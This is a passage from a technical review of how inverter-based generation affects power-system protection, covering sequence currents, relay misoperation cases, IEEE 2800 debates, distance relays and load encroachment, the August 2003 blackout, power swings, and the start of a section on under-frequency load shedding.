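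According to Slane and Mate, a synchronous generator typically supplies at least five times its rated current during a fault. An inverter can also reach about five times its rating, they write, but only for the few milliseconds before its controls react. Most relays average their measurements over about a cycle, so such a short spike does little to help them detect the fault. However, simultaneous spikes from many inverters might make some relays trip too early.

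Field records show that inverters can supply much less than their limit. *Fault Contributions From Inverter-Based Resources* (Nagpal, Saeed and colleagues, 2025) describes about 30 events from 25 years of operation, collected by engineers from the Californian utility PG&E, the relay manufacturer SEL and a consultancy. During one remote fault in June 2024, three solar and battery plants on the same line together reached 0.33 times the line's full-load current for half a cycle, and then stopped injecting current. Protection engineers usually assume a fault current of 1.0 to 1.3 times rating, but the events show that 1.0 is not a safe lower bound. The events were chosen to illustrate problems, so they are a poor guide to how often those problems happen.

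### Balanced and unbalanced faults

During a balanced fault, which is a short circuit across all three phases, a grid-following inverter normally supplies reactive current to support the voltage. Many inverters add this current in proportion to the voltage drop, using a constant called the K-factor. If K is 2 and the voltage falls by 30%, the inverter adds reactive current equal to 60% of its rated current. If the total current would then exceed the inverter's limit, it usually reduces the current that carries real power.

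A grid-forming inverter is controlled to hold its own voltage steady, which would produce a very large current during a fault without a limit. *Analysis and Enhancement of Incremental-Quantity-Based Distance Protection With Grid-Forming Inverters* (Johansson, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of limiting this current. One clips it at 1.2 times the inverter's rating, which makes the inverter resemble a source with extra resistance to the rest of the grid. The other lowers the inverter's voltage as if an extra coil were in the circuit. Both protect the transistors, but they change the angle between voltage and current in different ways, and many relays depend on that angle.

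Relays handle unbalanced faults, which involve only one or two phases, by splitting the three phase currents into balanced parts:

- positive sequence: I₁ = (Ia + a·Ib + a²·Ic) / 3
- negative sequence: I₂ = (Ia + a²·Ib + a·Ic) / 3
- zero sequence: I₀ = (Ia + Ib + Ic) / 3

Here a is a rotation of 120°. The phases peak in their normal order in the positive-sequence part, in reverse order in the negative-sequence part, and all together in the zero-sequence part, which needs a path through the ground.

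A healthy, evenly loaded line carries almost only positive-sequence current, so negative-sequence current is a sensitive sign of an unbalanced fault, even when the total current is no larger than the load current. Relays also use it to determine the fault's direction: near synchronous machines, the negative-sequence current leads the negative-sequence voltage by about 90° for a fault in front of the relay and lags it by about 90° for a fault behind. Relays also compare the angles of the negative- and zero-sequence currents to identify the faulted phase.

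These methods work because a synchronous machine offers negative-sequence current an easy path, as EPRI points out, whereas inverter controls often suppress it partly or fully. Patel, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Perspectives on Fault Current Injection Requirements in IEEE Std 2800-2022*, simulated a synchronous machine and solar inverters from three manufacturers. All three inverter models deliberately injected negative-sequence current. For a fault between two phases, with each plant initially producing 80 MW and no reactive power, the currents in per unit were:

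| Source | Positive-sequence reactive current | Negative-sequence reactive current |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous machine | 2.06 | 1.98 |
| Manufacturer 1 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Manufacturer 2 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Manufacturer 3 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

The inverters supplied about a quarter as much negative-sequence current as the synchronous machine, and they were harder to predict. Dividing the change in negative-sequence voltage by the change in current gives a rough measure of how a source behaves in a fault study. This ratio stayed between 0.147 and 0.149 for the machine across every fault type and starting condition, but ranged from 0.45 to 0.96 for the inverters. An engineer can therefore represent the machine with one number, but would need a detailed model of each inverter.

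### When the angle drifts

Ground faults near solar plants have caused relays to trip in error because the inverters' negative-sequence current drifted relative to the grid voltage. Nagpal and colleagues describe a case from March 2022 on a short line to a 30 MW solar plant, where the relays at the two ends used a permissive scheme. The fault was outside the line, on the grid side, so neither relay should have tripped. The sequence was:

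1. After 22 milliseconds, the grid-end relay wrongly placed the fault on the solar side for half a cycle and sent a permission signal.
2. The current's angle kept drifting, and the solar-end relay correctly placed the fault towards the grid.
3. At 42 milliseconds the permission signal arrived, and the solar-end relay tripped the line.

The relay that tripped had determined the direction correctly, but it acted on a permission signal based on an outdated reading. Nagpal and colleagues call this one of the most common types of line relay misoperation near inverters.

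Relays can also fail to recognise real faults. In August 2014, a fault struck a line to a 170 MW wind farm whose turbines used partial converters, a design that connects part of the generator directly to the grid. The negative-sequence current led the voltage by 155° instead of about 90°. The relay at the wind farm failed to recognise a forward fault reliably and identified the wrong phase as faulted. It tripped only after receiving a signal from the relay at the grid end, where conventional sources had supplied a normal fault current.

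Zero-sequence current is much more dependable because it flows through the grounded windings of the transformer that connects the plant, whatever the inverter does. Relays can use it for any ground fault as long as the transformer provides that path, but a fault between two phases without ground contact produces no zero-sequence current.

### Fault current from hour to hour

Suppose the plant in the earlier example of the line with two relays is a synchronous machine with a rated current of 800 A. Five times that gives the original fault current of 4,000 A. Around noon, the dispatch replaces the machine with an inverter plant of the same rating because solar power is cheaper. The plant sends most of its output down other lines, so the load on this line does not change, and the relay settings also stay the same.

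| Source feeding the fault | Fault current | Feeder relay trips after | Backup relay trips after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous machine, 5 times rating | 4,000 A | 0.30 s | 0.59 s |
| Inverters, 1.2 times rating | 960 A | 0.79 s | 1.9 s |
| Inverters, 0.7 times rating | 560 A | 2.1 s | 11 s |
| Inverters, 0.33 times rating | 264 A | Never | Never |

This is close to a worst case because it has only one source, ignores the line's impedance, and holds the machine's current constant when it would really decay. On most grids, other generators also feed the fault. WECC simulated replacing 20% of synchronous generation with sources capped at 1.1 times rated current. Fault current fell by less than 14% one bus away from the replaced plants and by less than 5% two buses away. The result is reassuring for a well-connected grid with a modest share of inverters, but WECC modelled the inverters as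 synchronous machines with a lower current cap, which leaves out the drifting angles recorded in the field.

A synchronous machine can supply fault current whenever it is connected, even at minimum output. Fault current therefore depends more on which machines operators keep running than on how much each one produces. Operators usually make this choice, called unit commitment, hours or a day ahead. Two dispatches can produce identical line flows but very different fault currents.

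When a fault occurred at about 6:30 one morning in February 2024, the solar panels at a group of inverter plants were idle and the batteries were still connected. The batteries had a rated current of 1,200 A, so engineers would have expected up to 1,560 A of fault current, but Nagpal and colleagues report about 860 A. Weather, grid conditions and control settings change a solar inverter's fault response, and Azzolini, Gurule and colleagues warn that a conventional study of fixed cases may miss these changes.

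Rules for reviewing relay settings work on a much longer timescale. Under the North American standard PRC-027-1, in the British Columbia version that WECC publishes, owners can either restudy relay coordination at least every six calendar years or compare fault currents with a baseline and restudy where the difference reaches 15%. The comparison also has a six-year limit, according to Texas RE's *Protection System Standards* (2024), a presentation by the reliability organisation for Texas. Both options suit a grid that changes as owners build and retire plants, but they would not reveal a fault current that halves around noon on sunny days and recovers by evening, unless the engineer included both cases in the study.

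### Changing the relay

Most digital relays can store several groups of settings and switch between them. In the example, a group for solar hours could lower the feeder relay's pickup to 330 A. At a fault current of 560 A, the relay would then operate in 1.3 seconds instead of 2.1. But if the line's largest load is 300 A, the pickup cannot go much lower, and the relay would still not detect a fault current of 264 A.

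The relay must also select the right settings group. If the synchronous machine is in the same substation, the position of its breaker is enough to determine the group. If fault current depends on machines many kilometres away, the relay needs a signal from elsewhere, perhaps from the control centre, and may apply the wrong settings when that signal is late or wrong. Each group also needs its own study.

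Measuring voltage as well as current can help an overcurrent relay distinguish a low-current fault from normal load. The IEC's standard for overcurrent relays, published in Slovenia by SIST (2010), includes this voltage-dependent protection. One type can trip only when voltage is low, so engineers can set its pickup below load current. Another lowers its pickup as voltage falls. Because a fault lowers voltage well beyond the faulted line, these relays still need time delays or directional elements to avoid tripping healthy lines.

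They also depend on a reliable voltage measurement. Relays detect a failed voltage circuit by checking for a voltage drop without the surge in current that a fault normally brings. Inverters can produce the same pattern during a real fault. In May 2024, a remote three-phase fault near two solar plants pulled voltage down to 79% of nominal, while the current at one relay rose only from about 2.5% to 7% of nominal. The relay falsely indicated a loss of voltage measurement. This indication lasted 500 milliseconds, until well after the fault had cleared, and undermined the protection elements that rely on voltage.

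Line differential protection avoids most of these problems by comparing the currents at both ends of a line. If both relays count current flowing into the line as positive, then on a healthy line

I_left + I_right ≈ 0

because whatever enters at one end leaves at the other. A fault inside the line gives the current somewhere else to go, and the sum is no longer close to zero. The inverter end can contribute nothing at all and the scheme will still work, provided the other end supplies enough current.

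Quintero, Lacerda and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of converter current limiting and prioritization on protection*, tested this in a simulated 39-bus grid, in an area where inverters supplied most of the fault current. Their relay used the ratio of the currents at the two ends of the line, which is about −1 on a healthy line and has a positive real part for a typical internal fault. It correctly detected internal faults with both grid-following and grid-forming inverters. During some faults outside the line, however, the ratio briefly entered the tripping region. In one case with grid-following inverters, the ratio for a healthy phase stayed there for three samples. Requiring a longer run of samples before tripping would prevent a false trip in such cases, but would make the relay slightly slower.

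Nagpal and colleagues also found differential protection generally reliable in the field, although harmonics tripped one negative-sequence differential element in August 2019 when there was no fault. Its main weaknesses are that it needs a fast communication channel between the two ends of the line and protects only that line, so a stuck breaker or a fault on the next line still requires other backup. Distance relays, which use voltage and current to estimate the distance to a fault, often provide this backup, but inverters can distort their measurements too.

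### IEEE 2800 and its critics

Another approach is to make inverters behave more predictably. IEEE 2800, a 2022 standard for inverter plants on transmission grids, requires each inverter to inject reactive current according to its terminal voltage during a balanced fault. In an unbalanced fault, the inverter must also inject negative-sequence current that depends on the negative-sequence voltage. For solar plants, batteries and wind turbines with full converters, this current must lead the negative-sequence voltage by 90° to 100°. For turbines with partial converters, the angle may be as large as 150°. The response must reach its target within 2.5 cycles and settle within four.

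The standard mainly helps relays that use angles. It does not raise the current limit, so it does little for relays that need more current. It is voluntary in the United States unless a local authority or grid owner adopts it, and many plants predate it. *Advanced Reactance Method* (2026) finds that more grid codes now require negative-sequence current, but it describes the injection as partly unreliable.

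Patel and colleagues, who work for a solar developer, object to the rule that lets an inverter at its current limit reduce its positive-sequence current, its negative-sequence current or both, as long as the positive-sequence current stays at least as large as the negative-sequence current. In their simulations of a fault between two phases, unequal currents raised or lowered the voltage on the healthy phase by about 10%. They propose that the ratio of current to voltage change should be the same for both sequences, to within about 5%, as it is in a synchronous machine.

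How quickly inverters must respond is more contentious. Kasztenny and colleagues, two of whom work for SEL, note that traditional high-voltage relays make decisions using about one cycle of data, and that the fastest relays and breakers can clear a fault in 1.5 cycles. An inverter that takes 2.5 cycles to respond may therefore be too late to help. They propose that the inverter freeze its normal controls for at least two cycles and add the current that a simple coil at its terminals would produce. Because that extra current follows the voltage almost immediately, relays could use familiar phase angles from the start of the fault.

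Wang, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) lean toward the opposite view in *How Inverter-based Resources (IBRs) Affect Protection Relay Elements*. They found that grid-forming inverters naturally produce negative-sequence current but do not all meet the standard, and that getting one to settle within four cycles took exhaustive tuning. They plan to recommend a longer settling time. The two positions are partly compatible, since a relay needs a good response in the first cycle or two and has little use for a precise final value that arrives after it has tripped. A revised standard could require a fast, rough response and relax the requirements for later cycles, but manufacturers would still have to show that existing designs can respond that fast.

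### Keeping enough fault current on the grid

A synchronous condenser is a synchronous machine that runs without a turbine to drive it. It draws a little power from the grid to keep turning and supplies fault current, inertia and reactive power. Many studies have looked at converting large retiring power stations into condensers, according to NREL, a US national laboratory for energy research. Because a condenser sells no energy, operators can keep it connected through the sunny hours when a power station would shut down for market reasons. However, it mainly helps the area around it, and the original problem returns if it goes out of service. Cost is also an obstacle, and Holbach, Ward and colleagues (2018), who studied falling fault currents on National Grid's transmission network in the United Kingdom, expected any remedy to be expensive.

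Operators can also require a minimum fault current in the scheduling software. *Short Circuit Current Constrained UC in High IBG-Penetrated Power Systems* (Chu and Teng, 2021) presents a unit-commitment model that keeps the short-circuit current at every bus above a chosen level. The exact constraint is highly nonlinear, so the model uses a conservative linear approximation. The software then keeps a synchronous machine running if shutting it down would leave too little fault current at any bus.

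A minimum fault-current requirement may add little cost if customers can shift their demand to suit it. *Analyzing the Impact of Demand Response on Short-Circuit Current* (Wang, Li and Badesa, 2025) found that coordinating flexible demand with the requirement raised total cost by only 0.3% on a 30-bus test grid. The increase could be larger on a real grid, especially where the nearest synchronous machine is old or far away. The minimum has to be based on the relay settings. In the two-relay example, a minimum of 480 A would be enough for the feeder relay but would leave the line without backup.

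## Distance relays, heavy loading and power swings

A distance relay divides the voltage at the relay by the current. A weak source lowers both during a fault, so on a grid of synchronous machines the result depends mainly on how far away the fault is, whichever generators are running. The same drop in current can leave an overcurrent relay below its pickup. Utilities therefore use distance relays widely on high-voltage lines, as main protection and as backup for the lines beyond. But heavy load can give the same reading as a distant fault, and inverters can shift the reading in either direction.

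### Measuring distance by division

The ratio of voltage to current is called impedance, and a line's impedance grows with its length. If a solid fault (one with no resistance of its own) occurs a fraction m of the way along a line with total impedance Z, the voltage at the relay is simply the voltage drop between the relay and the fault:

V = I × mZ, so V/I = mZ

On a 345 kV line with an impedance of 50 ohms, a fault 60% of the way along gives a reading of 30 ohms. A strong source might drive 5,000 A into the fault and leave 150 kV at the relay, while a weak one might drive 1,000 A and leave 30 kV, but the ratio of voltage to current is 30 ohms in both cases.

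Engineers plot the two parts of impedance on a graph called the impedance plane, with resistance on the horizontal axis and reactance on the vertical. A high-voltage line's impedance is nearly all reactance, so solid faults lie along a steep slope, here 85° from the horizontal. Load lies to the right because customers draw mostly real power, and light load lies far from the origin.

The relay trips when its reading stays inside a set region. The traditional region is a circle through the origin, called a mho characteristic. If the circle reaches Zr along the slope of the line, its reach at another angle φ is

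Zr × cos(85° − φ)

Digital relays also offer a four-sided region, called a quadrilateral, whose reach towards higher resistance is a separate setting.

Each relay has several regions, called zones, and zones with longer reaches have longer delays. The percentages and times below come from the simulated relays in *Power-Swing Blocking Scheme Based on Continuous and Higher-Order Incremental Quantities* (2026), applied to the 50-ohm line.

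| Zone | Reach | On the 50-ohm line | Trips within | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% of the line | 40 Ω | 5 ms | Faults that are certainly on this line |
| 2 | 135% | 67.5 Ω | 450 ms | The far end of the line |
| 3 | 200% | 100 Ω | 1,000 ms | Backup if a relay or breaker further on fails |

Zone 1 stops short of the far end of the line because small errors in the measurements or line data could otherwise make it trip for a fault on the next line. Zone 2 is set to reach past the far end, and its delay gives the next line's relays time to act first. Zone 3 has a longer delay, typically one to two seconds according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

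### When load looks like a distant fault

Heavy load increases the current and lowers the voltage, and both changes reduce the ratio of voltage to current. If the ratio falls far enough, the load enters zone 3, which engineers call load encroachment. The zone's time delay does not prevent a trip, since an overload can last for many minutes.

NERC's standard PRC-023 sets a minimum distance between load and relay zones. It covers lines of 200 kV and above and selected lines at lower voltages. Under its basic criterion, a relay must not trip when

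- the current is 150% of the line's highest seasonal rating, for the loading period nearest to four hours;
- the voltage is 85% of normal;
- the current lags the voltage by 30°.

Owners can use other criteria instead, such as 115% of the highest 15-minute rating. For a 345 kV line rated at 2,000 A, the basic calculation is

load impedance = (0.85 × 345,000 / √3) / (1.5 × 2,000) = 169,300 / 3,000 ≈ 56 Ω

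The relay's reach at 30° has to be shorter than that. The next table compares several loads with the example's zone 3, a circle that reaches 100 ohms along the line.

| Current | Voltage | Angle | Measured impedance | Zone 3 reach at that angle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 A | 100% | 20° | 100 Ω | 42 Ω | Stays in service |
| 2,400 A | 90% | 30° | 75 Ω | 57 Ω | Stays in service |
| 3,000 A | 85% | 30° | 56 Ω | 57 Ω | Trips after 1 second |
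| 2,400 A | 90% | 50° | 75 Ω | 82 Ω | Trips after 1 second |

This relay fails the rule by about one ohm, and cutting zone 3 to 98 ohms would make it comply. It would still trip in the last case, where the current is only 20% above the rating, because the rule tests one angle and the relay's circle reaches further at larger angles. A larger angle means the line is carrying more reactive power, which is common when voltage is low and nearby equipment is short of reactive power.

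Some digital relays can cut a wedge-shaped load area out of their zones, which protects against overload trips over a wider range of angles. The relay then does not trip for any balanced fault whose impedance falls inside the wedge, so a wider wedge gives less backup protection.

Dispatch that follows the N-1 rule should keep each line within its rating after any single loss, and its loading well outside zone 3, so load encroachment usually occurs only after several outages in a row. Higher ratings can reduce this margin, though. If the owner based the relay check on a fixed rating of 2,000 A and cool, windy weather later raises the limit by 40%, the software may load the line to 2,800 A. The relay is only required not to trip at currents up to 3,000 A, so the margin shrinks from 50% to 7%.

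### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a series of line trips in Ohio grew into a blackout that affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. It began with overgrown trees and a separate failure of an alarm system.

At 14:14, alarm software at FirstEnergy, the utility around Cleveland and Akron, stalled while processing an alarm. The server that ran it failed at 14:41. A backup server took over the stalled program along with everything else and failed 13 minutes later. Some operator screens then took up to 59 seconds to refresh. Technicians restarted the main server at 15:08, but the alarms still did not work, and the technicians did not check with the operators. The rest of the energy management system (EMS) mostly kept collecting correct measurements and sending them to neighbouring control centres. FirstEnergy's operators could have found these measurements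 by searching their displays, but they did not know they needed to.

Five of the line trips that followed show how the cause changed:

| Time | Line | Loading before the trip | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:05:41 | Harding–Chamberlin, 345 kV | 44% of rating | Contact with a tree |
| 15:32:03 | Hanna–Juniper, 345 kV | 88% of rating | Contact with a tree |
| 15:41:35 | Star–South Canton, 345 kV | 93% of emergency rating | Contact with a tree |
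| 16:05:55 | Dale–West Canton, 138 kV | 160–180% of normal rating | Sagged into a tree |
| 16:05:57 | Sammis–Star, 345 kV | 120% of rating | Zone 3 relay, with no fault |

The first four trips were correct responses to real faults. Each pushed more power onto the remaining lines, and lines in the underlying 138 kV network began to overload, sag and trip. When Dale–West Canton tripped, the current on Sammis–Star rose while the voltage at its Star end was about 91% of normal. Reactive flow on the line was almost ten times higher than earlier in the day. The relay's reading entered zone 3, and the relay tripped the line as its settings required.

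These figures allow a rough test of the later rule, PRC-023. FirstEnergy rated Sammis–Star at 1,310 MVA, or about 2,190 A. At 120% of that current and 91% voltage, the impedance was about 69 ohms. PRC-023 would have required the relay not to trip at 52 ohms and 30°. If the line's impedance also had an angle of about 85°, a relay with a circular zone that only just met the rule would not have tripped at 69 ohms for load angles up to about 45°. At larger angles, it would have tripped the line despite meeting the rule.

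The loss of Sammis–Star cut the 345 kV path from south-eastern Ohio into northern Ohio. Over the next five minutes, another thirteen important lines tripped on zone 3 relays, or on zone 2 relays in Michigan that their owners had set to reach far beyond the line with no intentional delay. At 16:10:38, northern Ohio lost its last 345 kV link to the east, and power for Cleveland and Detroit surged around the other side of Lake Erie, peaking at 3,700 MW from Ontario into Michigan. By 16:13, more than 508 generating units had shut down.

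The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that the zone 2 and zone 3 relays did not cause the blackout but greatly expanded it and sped it up. Without those trips, each overloaded line might have stayed in service for another 20 to 30 minutes before sagging into something. The Dale–West Canton line had lasted 20 minutes. The grid was still stable between trips, so operators or automatic equipment might have had time to disconnect customers. In the investigators' simulations, dropping 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis–Star tripped prevented the cascade.

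Extra time would have helped only if someone had used it to reduce the load. FirstEnergy's operators began to suspect serious trouble at about 15:42, after calls from neighbours and their own technicians, but shed no load in the remaining 24 minutes. The relays worked without the failed EMS, but their settings were based on the assumption that the load would stay within bounds, and the operators who could have reduced it depended on the EMS.

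In February 2004, NERC ordered owners to review zone 3 relays on all lines of 230 kV and above. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force asked NERC to add important 115 kV and 138 kV lines, along with zone 2 relays set to behave like zone 3. It also called for mandatory reliability standards with penalties, and the US Congress made the standards enforceable in 2005. PRC-023, which covers relays on transmission lines, followed. *Generator Relay Loadability* (2013) sets out a companion standard, PRC-025, for relays at power plants, which is meant to stop generators from tripping in disturbances that pose no risk of damage to them.

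### Power swings

When a fault clears or a line trips, generators at opposite ends of a grid may speed up and slow down relative to one another for several seconds. The power on the lines between them then rises and falls, which is called a power swing. The swing is stable if the generators settle at a new angle relative to one another, and unstable if they lose synchronism.

A simple model has equal voltages at both ends, an angle δ between them and a total impedance ZT. A distance relay beyond a source impedance ZS measures

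Z = (ZT/2) × (1 − j cot(δ/2)) − ZS

where j is a rotation of 90°. As δ grows, the reading moves sideways across the impedance plane towards the line. Give the 50-ohm line a source of 15 ohms at each end, all with the same impedance angle, so that ZT is 80 ohms. At δ = 180°, the reading is 25 ohms, exactly what a solid three-phase fault halfway along the line would produce. The voltage at that point really is zero for an instant, although nothing there has failed.

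The reading enters the zones well before that, at 85° for zone 3, 102° for zone 2 and 128° for zone 1. In the earlier example of a corridor carrying 1,000 MW, the generators could swing to almost 150° and still recover. Zone 1 might therefore disconnect a line during a swing that the grid would otherwise have survived. A separate NERC standard, PRC-026, covers relays that might trip during stable swings and normally tests them at an angle of 120°.

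#### Blocking

Power-swing blocking prevents such trips by measuring how fast the relay's impedance reading changes. The reading jumps to its new value almost at once during a fault but moves gradually during a swing. The usual method places two boundaries, called blinders, on each side of the line's impedance and times how long the reading takes to pass from the outer to the inner one. If it takes longer than a set time, the relay blocks some or all of its zones.

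Heavy load leaves little space for the boundaries. In the example, zone 3 extends 50 ohms to each side of the line's impedance, but the PRC-023 load point is only 46 ohms to the side, so a straight boundary cannot pass between them. One solution is to leave zone 3 unblocked, relying on its one-second delay, and to protect the faster zones with boundaries at 46 and 34 ohms. A swing crosses these at 82° and 99°. The crossing takes 48 milliseconds if the two ends of the grid differ in frequency by 1 Hz, but only 16 milliseconds if they differ by 3 Hz. An ordinary relay needs about 16 milliseconds to register a fault, so at that speed the timer can no longer distinguish a swing from a fault.

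Blocking must also end if a fault occurs during the swing. Negative-sequence current is a convenient sign of an unbalanced fault because a swing affects all three phases equally. The sign is less reliable when inverters suppress this current, and a balanced fault does not produce it.

Another method tracks the voltage at the electrical centre of the swing. With equal sources, this voltage is proportional to cos(δ/2), and a relay can estimate it from its own voltage and current. It changes smoothly during a swing and suddenly during a fault. The method needs no boundaries on the impedance plane, so it does not have to leave room there for heavy load. *Power-Swing Blocking and Out-of-Step Tripping Scheme Using the Swing Center Voltage* (2026) applies this principle to grids with inverters.

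#### Out-of-step tripping

Generators that have lost step face repeated surges of current and torque if they stay connected, so out-of-step tripping deliberately separates the grid. The relay checks whether the impedance has crossed the whole plane, entering on one side and leaving on the other, which a stable swing never does. It often delays the trip until the two parts of the grid are closer in angle again, because a breaker has more difficulty interrupting current when they are in opposite phase.

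Engineers try to choose split points that leave each part of the grid with roughly enough generation for its customers. In 2003, the grid instead split wherever a line's reading happened to enter a relay zone. Most of New England and the Canadian Maritime provinces separated with enough generation to survive, but several other islands did not have enough. Reconnecting at the wrong moment is also risky. One Michigan line reclosed automatically with a 70° angle difference between its ends because it had no relay to check the angle first, though investigators found no sign of damage to local generators.

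#### Faster swings and different paths

With synchronous machines, inertia limits how fast a power swing moves. Halving the inertia doubles the acceleration for the same imbalance, so blocking timers set for a grid with more inertia may be too slow. A grid-forming inverter's angle depends on its control software, not a heavy rotor, and its current limiter can change the path of the impedance the relay measures.

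If a limiter raises the effective source impedance at one end from 15 to 65 ohms, the centre of the swing in the simple model moves from the middle of the line to the relay's terminals. A stronger limit would move it behind the relay, where the reading might never cross the line's zones. An out-of-step relay that engineers placed with synchronous machines in mind could then fail to detect the loss of step. *Power Swing Trajectory Influenced by Virtual Impedance-Based Current-Limiting Strategy* (2025) examines limiters that imitate extra impedance, and *Impact and Mitigation of Current Saturation Algorithms in Grid-Forming Inverters* (2025) examines those that clip the current.

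Blocking schemes are laborious to test because fault position, fault resistance and clearing time can combine in many ways. *Power-Swing Blocking Scheme Based on Continuous and Higher-Order Incremental Quantities* simulates two parallel 150 km lines at 220 kV, with either a synchronous machine or a grid-forming inverter at one end. A balanced fault on one line starts each swing. Five fault positions, five resistances and nine clearing times, from 40 milliseconds to 10 seconds, make 225 cases for each source. The scheme under test uses incremental quantities, the differences between present measurements and those from a few cycles earlier.

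### How inverters disturb the measurement

A distance relay can calculate six impedances, one for each phase to ground and one for each pair of phases, but only those that include the faulted phases give the right distance, so it must first identify those phases. Slane and Mate describe two common ways to do this. One compares the voltage angles of the phases, and the other compares the sizes of the positive-, negative- and zero-sequence currents. Both use thresholds based on how synchronous generators respond to faults. An inverter may supply different proportions of sequence current, so the relay can select the wrong impedance or none. In August 2014, for example, a wind-farm relay identified the wrong phase. That event and the false trip of a solar plant's line in March 2022 also showed that shifting current angles can cause the relay's check of fault direction to fail.

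Errors in reach arise even when phase and direction are correct. Most faults have some resistance, Rf, and current usually flows into them from both ends of the line. The relay measures only its own current, Is, and not the remote current, Ir. Its reading is therefore

V/I = mZ + Rf × (1 + Ir/Is)

When both ends of a line supply similar currents, a 5-ohm fault adds 10 ohms to the resistance the relay measures, which a quadrilateral zone can allow for. An inverter's current limit keeps the current from its end of the line small. If the far end supplies five times as much current, in phase with the inverter's, the same fault adds 30 ohms to the measurement at the inverter's end.

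The angle matters as much as the size. If the remote current lags the inverter's by 30°, the extra term lowers the measured reactance by 12.5 ohms. A fault 90% of the way along the 50-ohm line then appears to be at about 65%, and zone 1 may trip for a fault outside its reach. If the remote current leads by 30°, a fault at 60% appears to be at 85%, and zone 1 fails to trip.

Johansson and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, note that both errors appear in field records and simulations. They also mention that an inverter's changing output can make the reading move in and out of zone 2. The relay restarts its delay each time the reading leaves the zone, so it may trip too late or never.

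### Relay tests with grid-forming inverters

Johansson and colleagues compared a conventional quadrilateral zone 1 with a distance element based on incremental quantities. They simulated a 100 km, 220 kV line with a relay at one end set to reach 80% of the line. The source behind the relay was either a synchronous machine or a 300 MW grid-forming inverter. The inverter's limiter either clipped the current or imitated an added inductor. They tested each source with 54 balanced faults, combining nine positions with six resistances from zero to 15 ohms.

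The incremental element works in four steps:

1. It subtracts the voltages and currents of two cycles earlier from the present ones, which leaves only the change since the fault began.
2. From this change, it calculates how much the voltage would have fallen at the 80% point.
3. It compares the fall with the voltage that was there before the fault.
4. It adds up the differences over time and trips if the running total passes a threshold.

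A solid fault exactly at the 80% point brings the voltage there to zero, so the calculated fall equals the original voltage. For a nearer fault the calculated fall is larger, and for one further away it is smaller. With an ordinary source of impedance ZS and a solid fault at fraction m,

calculated fall / original voltage = (ZS + 0.8Z) / (ZS + mZ)

If ZS is 0.3Z, the ratio is 1.38 for a fault at 50% and 0.92 for one at 90%. If ZS rises to 2Z, as it might when an inverter limits its current, the ratios become 1.12 and 0.97. They are still on the correct sides of 1, but with a smaller margin. Fault resistance reduces the calculated fall further.

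The inverters also added a 100 Hz ripple to the running total. Faults inside and outside the zone could produce similar totals, so no single threshold separated them. Johansson and colleagues therefore used duration instead, and their element trips when the total has stayed above zero for about 10 milliseconds, one period of the ripple.

With the coil-like limiter, the new element detected faults of up to 15 ohms at 45% of the line, 10 ohms at 60% and 8 ohms at 75%. It did not trip for any fault at 90% or beyond, whereas the conventional relay tripped wrongly for most of them. The new element's decisions were almost the same as with the synchronous machine. With the clipping limiter, it detected faults of up to 8 ohms at 20% and 5 ohms at 70%, but tripped wrongly for 2-ohm faults beyond the zone. Both relays missed a 10-ohm fault at the middle of the line. The conventional relay had particular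 trouble with resistive faults close to it, where the line's impedance is small and the resistance term dominates, but it did better than the new element near the edge of the zone.

The choice of limiter mattered about as much as the choice of relay. A limiter that acts like a coil keeps the inverter's current closer to the angle that relays expect, which supports the proposal by Kasztenny and colleagues to make inverters respond like a simple coil for the first cycles of a fault. The results cover only balanced faults on one line with one inverter. Balanced faults are hard cases for incremental relays near inverters, but most real faults are unbalanced.

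*Geometry of Distance Protection* (2025) starts from the surrounding grid. It calculates the set of impedances that a relay could measure in normal operation and during each type of fault, for any mix of synchronous machines and inverters. Where two sets overlap, the relay cannot tell the conditions apart by impedance alone. The proposed remedy is for inverters to add a small auxiliary signal, optimised to separate the sets. This would need cooperation between inverter and relay manufacturers. The sets also depend on which generators are running, so a signal designed for one dispatch might not suit another.

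*Reachability-based Time-domain Distance Protection* (2026) uses instantaneous values and tests a phase-to-phase fault on a 14-bus grid with five grid-forming inverters under three kinds of control. The relay's model treats every inverter as a plain voltage source. During one simulated fault, some current limiters activated and slightly lowered the voltage at the relay. Such a method has to tolerate that mismatch, which would probably grow with tighter current limits or more inverters nearby.

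### Loading failures and inverter failures

Heavy flow and low voltage caused the zone 3 trips of 2003, with no inverters involved. More margin in the dispatch, faster load shedding or shorter zones would have reduced the risk. Relays near inverters can misjudge a fault's phase, direction or distance even on a line with plenty of spare capacity, because the inverters supply too little fault current or supply it at the wrong angle. Lowering the line's flow does not correct either problem. Dispatch contributes to these errors mainly by deciding which synchronous machines stay connected.

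Loading determines the angle at which a power swing starts and how much further that angle can grow before generators lose step, while inertia and inverter controls influence the swing's speed and path.

The remedies can also conflict. Suppose a 10-ohm fault occurs halfway along the 50-ohm line, and the far end supplies five times as much current as the inverter, in phase with it. The relay measures about 62 ohms of resistance and 25 of reactance. The PRC-023 load point is at 49 ohms of resistance and 28 of reactance, so the fault looks like a lighter load than one the relay must ignore. A zone wide enough to detect the fault would also make the relay trip on heavy load, so keeping the zone narrow leaves the fault to other protection. Line differential protection can detect such a fault, but a distance relay in its usual role as backup cannot.

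## Under-frequency load shedding with low inertia and rooftop solar

FirstEnergy's operators shed no load before the cascade of August 2003. Under-frequency load shedding (UFLS) is automatic, but it responds only to falling frequency, so it could not have relieved Ohio's overloaded lines while the wider grid still had enough generation. It is meant to save a grid, or a part that has split off, when it loses more generation than its reserves can replace. UFLS has to stop the frequency decline before the remaining generators disconnect to protect themselves.

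Inverters reduce the grid's inertia, so frequency falls faster and under-frequency load shedding (UFLS) relays have less time to act. Rooftop solar also weakens UFLS, because the customers a relay disconnects may be drawing little power from the grid, or even supplying it.

### From falling frequency to an open breaker

A UFLS relay usually sits in a substation that supplies a town or a few districts. It estimates frequency by timing voltage cycles, which last 16.67 milliseconds at 60 Hz and 16.95 at 59 Hz. The relay uses several cycles because a nearby fault can shift the waveform and make one cycle look too long or too short. If frequency falls below the relay's set point, a timer starts. If frequency is still below the set point when the timer runs out, the relay opens the breaker of a feeder, a medium-voltage line that supplies a group of customers.

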